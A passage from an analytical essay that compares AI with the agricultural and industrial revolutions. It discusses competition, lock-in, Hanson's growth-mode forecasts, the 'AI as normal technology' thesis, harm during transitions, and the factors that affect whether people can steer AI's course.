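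He describes two ways this could happen again. Competition might produce a stable arrangement that lasts because technology has stopped advancing and nothing new can disturb it. Or it might change what the competitors want, so that even if they later gained control of events, they would choose differently from their predecessors. Digital minds that can copy and alter themselves might lose any trait that made them less productive. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience if it did not help them compete. In space, settlers who used all their resources for further settlement might gradually displace those who did not.

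Modern life may make this seem less likely than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He gives two reasons why the freedom to make such choices may not last. Incomes are now far above what people need to survive, but that surplus could disappear if growth reaches physical limits and population keeps rising. Technology also changes so fast now that competition has little time to eliminate institutions that suit it badly. MacAskill expects technological maturity to protect rulers, but in Assadi's account it would give competition enough time to eliminate these institutions.

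Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. Independent groups could coordinate without a government, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. Or defence could be so strong that each group could safely ignore its competitors. Andaman Islanders, for example, kept foraging partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

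If competition prevails whenever all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If these probabilities were, for illustration, 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the bound would be 21 per cent. If all three were equal, each would have to be under about 37 per cent to bring the bound below 5 per cent. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be about the distant future to dismiss the possibility, and he does not recommend particular figures. He adds that the result should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first. The bound's premise may also be wrong, because competition might be too weak to determine much even if none of the three conditions held.

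Both accounts allow for permanence, but they differ over contingency. If competition would produce the same efficient settlers whoever went into space first, the outcome would be permanent without depending on anything people do now, so it would meet MacAskill's second condition but not his first. Assadi thinks world government, binding agreements and strong defence could stop uncontrolled competition, but MacAskill lists close equivalents among the ways bad values might become permanent. Assadi accepts that attempts to stop competition could fail or create serious new risks.

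History is little help in choosing between the two. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown over time, from bands to empires to superpowers. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

### The order in which changes arrive

Which of these possibilities becomes more likely may depend on what AI changes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) compares three illustrative paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Extremely capable systems then appear in a world whose institutions are much like today's. On the second, AI speeds up the economy and research before the intelligence explosion. People learn by trial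 and error to handle autonomous AI systems, but many lose their jobs and others become enormously rich. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements.

The argument is about path dependence in Page's narrow sense, because the same changes could lead to different results if they happened in a different order. Governments that already had reliable AI advisers and good ways to check each other's promises might agree to slow down before building superintelligence. If superintelligence came first, those tools would arrive too late to help with that decision. Forethought suggests that people could change the order by funding some applications earlier than others or speeding up their adoption.

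The benefits of developing AI tools in a particular order are uncertain. Tools that help officials foresee a crisis could also help them foresee a revolt, and better forecasting is one of MacAskill's reasons for thinking that future rulers might keep power. If AI systems that shape what people read and believe came first and misled people, voters and officials would be less prepared for later developments. Forethought acknowledges this danger and recommends finding ways to measure which tools are trustworthy.

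Forethought doubts that an intelligence explosion will come before any other large change. Technologies rarely advance in a single large jump, and the AI systems of 2025 already seemed close to being able to drive other important changes. But Forethought does not give probabilities for the three paths, and it is more confident that the order of changes matters than about what the order will be.

Work on the early changes may also achieve more than work on the later ones. People can predict the early changes better, and nobody can go back later to improve them. Later problems will probably attract many more people, and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Someone who doesn't know how other star systems should be governed may still be able to judge whether an AI adviser misleads the officials who use it. But Forethought does not advise everyone to work on whatever comes first, since the earliest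 changes may be small and some later ones need long preparation.

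## Where comparisons with past transitions mislead about AI

People who compare AI with farming and industrialisation use the comparison to support four different claims: that AI will change society enormously, that economic growth will jump, that adoption will be gradual, and that nobody can steer the outcome. Each claim depends on a different similarity, so a comparison that supports one may give no support to another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible, global risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its continuity with the recent past. Using a separate precedent for each claim is more careful than using one for everything, although it lets an author pick whichever precedent suits the claim.

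### The size of the change

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, like electricity and the digital computer. Such technologies have many uses and transform economies, armies and politics, usually very gradually. If AI ultimately replaced human labour in most domains, it would be a rarer kind of technology, and the closest precedents would be farming and industrialisation.

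The relevant similarity between AI and past transitions here is the share of human activity that changes. If AI comes to do most human work, the comparison gives a sense of how large that change would be, but it is not evidence that AI will do most human work.

Even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a precedent. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and raises the question of what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. This weakens the common reassurance, found in Trajtenberg's *AI as the next GPT* (2017), that dismal prophecies about great technological advances have rarely come true. Prophecies of mass unemployment failed partly because there was other work that only people could do, and the historical record doesn't guarantee that there always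 will be.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to forecast a jump in growth from history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. For most of that time nobody recorded output, so the figures come from estimates of population and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. He then treated history as a series of "modes", each with a constant growth rate, and combined an old mode *x* with a new one *y* by this formula:

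C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the two modes add up. A higher value makes the switch to the faster mode sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which grew alongside farming and improved it.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
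|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | Not applicable |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

If another growth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double in about two weeks (6.3 years is 329 weeks, and 329 divided by 145 is 2.3). Within six years of becoming noticeable, such a mode would multiply the economy by more than all growth since two million BC has. Hanson forecast this only if faster modes are possible and resemble the earlier ones.

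The forecast is fragile. A simpler version of the model, which adds four modes together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but puts the next doubling time anywhere between about three weeks and four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The abstract of a later version claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

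Hanson tested both versions on the data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold. His preferred version has since predicted too much growth. For 2020, when the farming and industrial modes were supposed to be equally large, it averages their growth rates, which are below 0.1 per cent and about 11 per cent a year. The result is roughly 5.5 per cent, whereas the world economy has usually grown by 3 to 4 per cent a year since 2000.

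More fundamentally, the forecast assumes that successive transitions speed up growth by similar amounts, and there have been only two. Hanson added a third figure, from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, but admitted that it is not obviously comparable. The figures for early output are also too rough to show what pattern growth followed. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, it seems undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but this could reflect either a new growth mode or one long acceleration.

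A weaker conclusion, the "ignorance perspective" in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, is easier to defend. It holds that people who don't understand why growth sped up before should give some probability to its speeding up again. Growth has been steady or slowing for decades, but the organization notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

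Other forecasts of explosive growth rely on a mechanism instead of a historical pattern. If AI can do all human work, machines can produce more machines without more people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that explosive growth depends on a "knife edge". In a simple model, output is proportional to capital raised to a power α. The growth rate stays constant if α is exactly 1, falls if α is lower and rises without limit if α is higher.

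If investors always reinvest the same share of output, and nothing wears out, capital grows at a rate proportional to K^(α−1). By the time capital has increased a thousandfold, the growth rate has halved if α is 0.9 and doubled if α is 1.1. With α at 0.9, diminishing returns would eventually end an explosion, but only after a change larger than industrialisation. Historians can't estimate α for a fully automated economy, because people have done essential work in every economy so far.

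A growth model also leaves out who owns the machines and how the owners treat everyone else. Even if Hanson were right about the next doubling time, we still wouldn't know whether the resulting society would be free.

### AI as normal technology

The claim that AI adoption will be gradual has the best historical support. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity had large effects on productivity, but only after long delays. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?* for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, also expects the full effect of AI to take time. Gradual adoption can still have a large effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. General-purpose technologies keep prompting further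 inventions, so their effect on growth lasts longer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a theory on the record of past technologies in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same stages as earlier technologies, over decades, and that people and institutions will shape the result. They do not mean that its effects will be minor, since they compare it to the Industrial Revolution. They say that their view "rejects technological determinism" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

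Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, sets out four stages:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Firms turn the models into products, such as programs that write code.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations, laws and whole industries adapt.

He expects the fourth stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software. His precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The gains came after about 40 years, when firms had learned to put power wherever they needed it, rearranged the floor around an assembly line, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

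Narayanan also measured one obstacle to adoption, unreliability. An AI system that succeeds 70 per cent of the time may always succeed on the same tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it much less useful. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

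Even a perfect tool can raise output only so much if other parts of the job still take time. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what is delivered. If coding took no time, an engineer could finish a project in two thirds of the time and so complete 50 per cent more projects a year, which is a large gain but would not come close to ending the profession.

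This argument assumes that people will still do the work of the later stages. An electric motor could not help redesign a factory, but an AI system might help to reorganise a firm, train its staff and draft its new rules. If it could do those things well, the 40 years that electrification took would be a poor guide to the pace of AI adoption. Other delays would remain. Narayanan mentions clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and regulators who forbid some uses for good reasons.

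He accepts that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. He doubts that achieving this in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main difference from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and practical use.

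The view that AI is a normal technology does not depend on how good any one model is. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* finds it strange that the view gained supporters because of disappointment with GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. That is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test in the short run, because a brilliant new model followed by slow adoption would also fit it.

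Average adoption may also be the wrong thing to measure. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that developing proper governance is urgent, and that could be true even if most firms adopt AI slowly. A government could use AI to watch its opponents long before the typical factory had reorganised. AI could therefore cause an early and lasting change in who holds power while spreading slowly through the economy.

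A change can also be gradual without anyone being able to direct it. Farming spread over thousands of years, and nobody directed it. Narayanan thinks decades of adoption give people a chance to decide how to use AI, but the extra time helps only those who can tell what is going wrong and have the means to change it.

### Harm during the transition

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison but reaches a gloomier conclusion. It argues that farming and industrialisation left most of the people they immediately affected worse off. Farming brought more food but about ten thousand years of poorer health and shorter lives. Industrial towns brought crowding, pollution and disease for closer to a hundred years. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, if a reasonably good future with superintelligence has arrived by 2040, people will widely agree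 that AI did more harm than good for some period along the way.

Not all the evidence agrees with this. Crafts concludes that the first Industrial Revolution is not a template for a technology that badly damages workers' living standards. Both findings can be true, since wages may hold up in a town where many children die of infectious disease. One reader of the essay also objected that factories did not create all of these harms, because large cities had been deadly since Roman times and child labour was already normal.

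The choice of cases is another weakness, as the essay admits. Farming and industry inspired its thesis, so they can't be an independent test of it. The other examples came from a list ChatGPT wrote, and the argument that they had done harm came from its answer to a leading follow-up question. Vaccines and modern sanitation, by contrast, helped people from the start. The essay's explanation is that technologies that do good directly tend to help at once, while those that change production and coordination tend to help the powerful first. If that is right, AI could belong to both groups, depending on its use.

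The essay also considers that AI's harmful phase might last about one year, continuing a trend in which such phases shortened from ten thousand years to a hundred. Like Hanson's forecast, this extrapolates from two data points.

Still, the reply corrects a mistake, because a good end state does not compensate the people who died before it arrived. The length of a harmful phase may also be more contingent than the end state. The same reader doubted that London needed to wait until the nineteenth century for better sewers, since Rome had built aqueducts so much earlier. Even if Britain would have industrialised whatever anyone did, fewer Londoners might have died of cholera. Narayanan and Kapoor would not object, because their essay cites the rapid urbanisation of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for the disruption that AI could cause.

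### Five differences that affect control

The position of the people involved in AI differs in at least five ways from that of Garfinkel's early farmer or his Englishman of 1780. The claim that nobody can steer AI depends on their positions being much the same.

Farming began separately in at least 11 regions, while AI is developing in one connected world where researchers read the same papers and buy the same chips. Separate development makes it less likely that a bad arrangement will take hold everywhere. If ten isolated regions each have a 30 per cent chance of settling into some bad arrangement, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If one connected world settles only once, the chance that everybody ends up with a bad arrangement is 30 per cent. The world is clearly connected, but it may not settle on a single arrangement, since countries with the same technology still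 have different governments.

Speed can help or hinder people's control over a transition. The change to farming took thousands of years, so no early farmer lived to see its results. Even on Narayanan's estimate, AI will transform work within a few decades, so many of the people now making decisions about it will be able to observe the consequences and correct some mistakes. If the change takes only years, they might not have time to correct them. AI will almost certainly spread faster than farming did, but whether it will take years or decades is disputed.

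Farmers did not set out to create states, but many AI companies have said that they are racing towards recursive self-improvement, according to Narayanan. Opponents can therefore argue against an outcome before it happens, which foragers could not do, so people have somewhat more influence than they had in earlier transitions. But developers' announced aims mostly concern what AI will be able to do. The pioneers David studied also had clear aims, yet they did not foresee the systems that grew up around their choices.

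The number of people making decisions also differs. Millions of households took up farming, whereas a few firms and governments develop the most capable AI. Sterelny argues that history is more contingent when fewer people make the decisions. Control over AI development is clearly concentrated now, but many firms and households decide how to use a model once it is on sale. Cheaper models could spread control over development too.

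The fifth difference, the least certain and possibly the most important, is that AI systems might pursue goals and enforce laws, which a plough or a steam engine cannot do. MacAskill's case for lasting institutions depends on this possibility. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds that AI automates cognitive work and can operate on a global scale, so its impact could differ from that of earlier automation. This difference could make an early choice last much longer, or lead to an outcome that nobody had chosen.

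Narayanan expects people to remain in control of AI, as a crane operator does while the machine lifts the load. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems behaved as intended, and he wants laws to prevent it. Whether his comparison holds depends partly on what people permit, so it can't be used to show that human control is secure.

### Only survivors can look back

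Historians can study only the transitions that humanity survived. If a past technology had carried a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, any historian looking back would still find that humanity had survived. Humanity's survival of past transitions is therefore weak evidence that such transitions are safe.

This selection effect probably distorts the history of farming and steam power very little, because it is hard to see how either could have killed everyone in its early stages. AI may be able to, and if so, humanity's survival of technologies that could not is almost no evidence that it will survive AI.

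Smaller failures did leave traces. Because farmers elsewhere survived, archaeologists can now excavate a village whose harvest failed. But competition also removed much of the evidence about alternatives. Farmers displaced most foragers, and states absorbed most stateless peoples, often before anyone recorded how they lived. The societies that survived are therefore more alike than the full range that once existed, which makes the outcome look more inevitable than it may have been. This second bias is easier to establish than the first because displacement is well documented, but nobody can measure how much variety was lost.

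### Mistakes in both directions

Comparing only coarse outcomes makes the course of AI look more fixed than it is. Farming spread nearly everywhere and states followed, but farming societies differed greatly in how free their members were. Their history therefore doesn't show that AI will lead to one kind of society. Similarly, using the word "automation" for the futures that Barnett and Drago describe obscures the difference between them.

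Looking only at the differences between AI and past transitions can make AI's course seem more open than it is. Having few decision-makers does not give any of them control if they compete as strongly as farmers and states once did. Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single developer. Five firms can thus produce nearly the same result as a much larger number, unless they make an enforceable agreement. Stated aims may also be a poor guide to what developers will do, because a developer may sincerely want to slow down but fear that a rival will not.

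Which mistake is worse depends on how strong competition turns out to be and whether governments can restrain it. Past transitions show that competition can be very strong, but none involved a few identifiable developers that governments could negotiate with. Restraint over nuclear weapons is a closer precedent, although inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than they can determine what a computer program is for.

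The table assesses all three transitions against the five criteria for several end states. Judgements marked "evidence" rest on observed cases, and those marked "conjecture" rest on models, incentives or imagined futures.

| Question | Agriculture | Industrialisation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were there at least two feasible outcomes? | Evidence: farmers lived both with and without states | Evidence: democracies and dictatorships both industrialised. Conjecture: growth might have faded instead | Conjecture: writers describe several outcomes, but none has yet occurred |
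| Would each sustain itself? | Evidence: states spread and persisted. Conjecture: large stateless societies could have lasted beside them | Evidence: different forms of government have lasted for generations. Conjecture: they will last for many centuries | Conjecture: AI could keep very different institutions in place |
| Does competition favour one? | Evidence: farmers usually displaced foragers | Evidence: industrial countries overpowered others. Conjecture: one form of government wins in the end | Evidence: developers are racing. Conjecture: autonomous systems will displace tools |
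| Can later shocks undo the difference? | Evidence: some peoples gave up farming, but never across a continent | Evidence: wars and revolutions have changed governments without ending industry | Conjecture: advanced technology could make such shocks rarer |
| Does the difference matter to how people live? | Evidence, though poorly measured: freedom and equality varied widely | Evidence: political freedom still varies widely | Conjecture: much depends on who controls the systems and who shares the gains |
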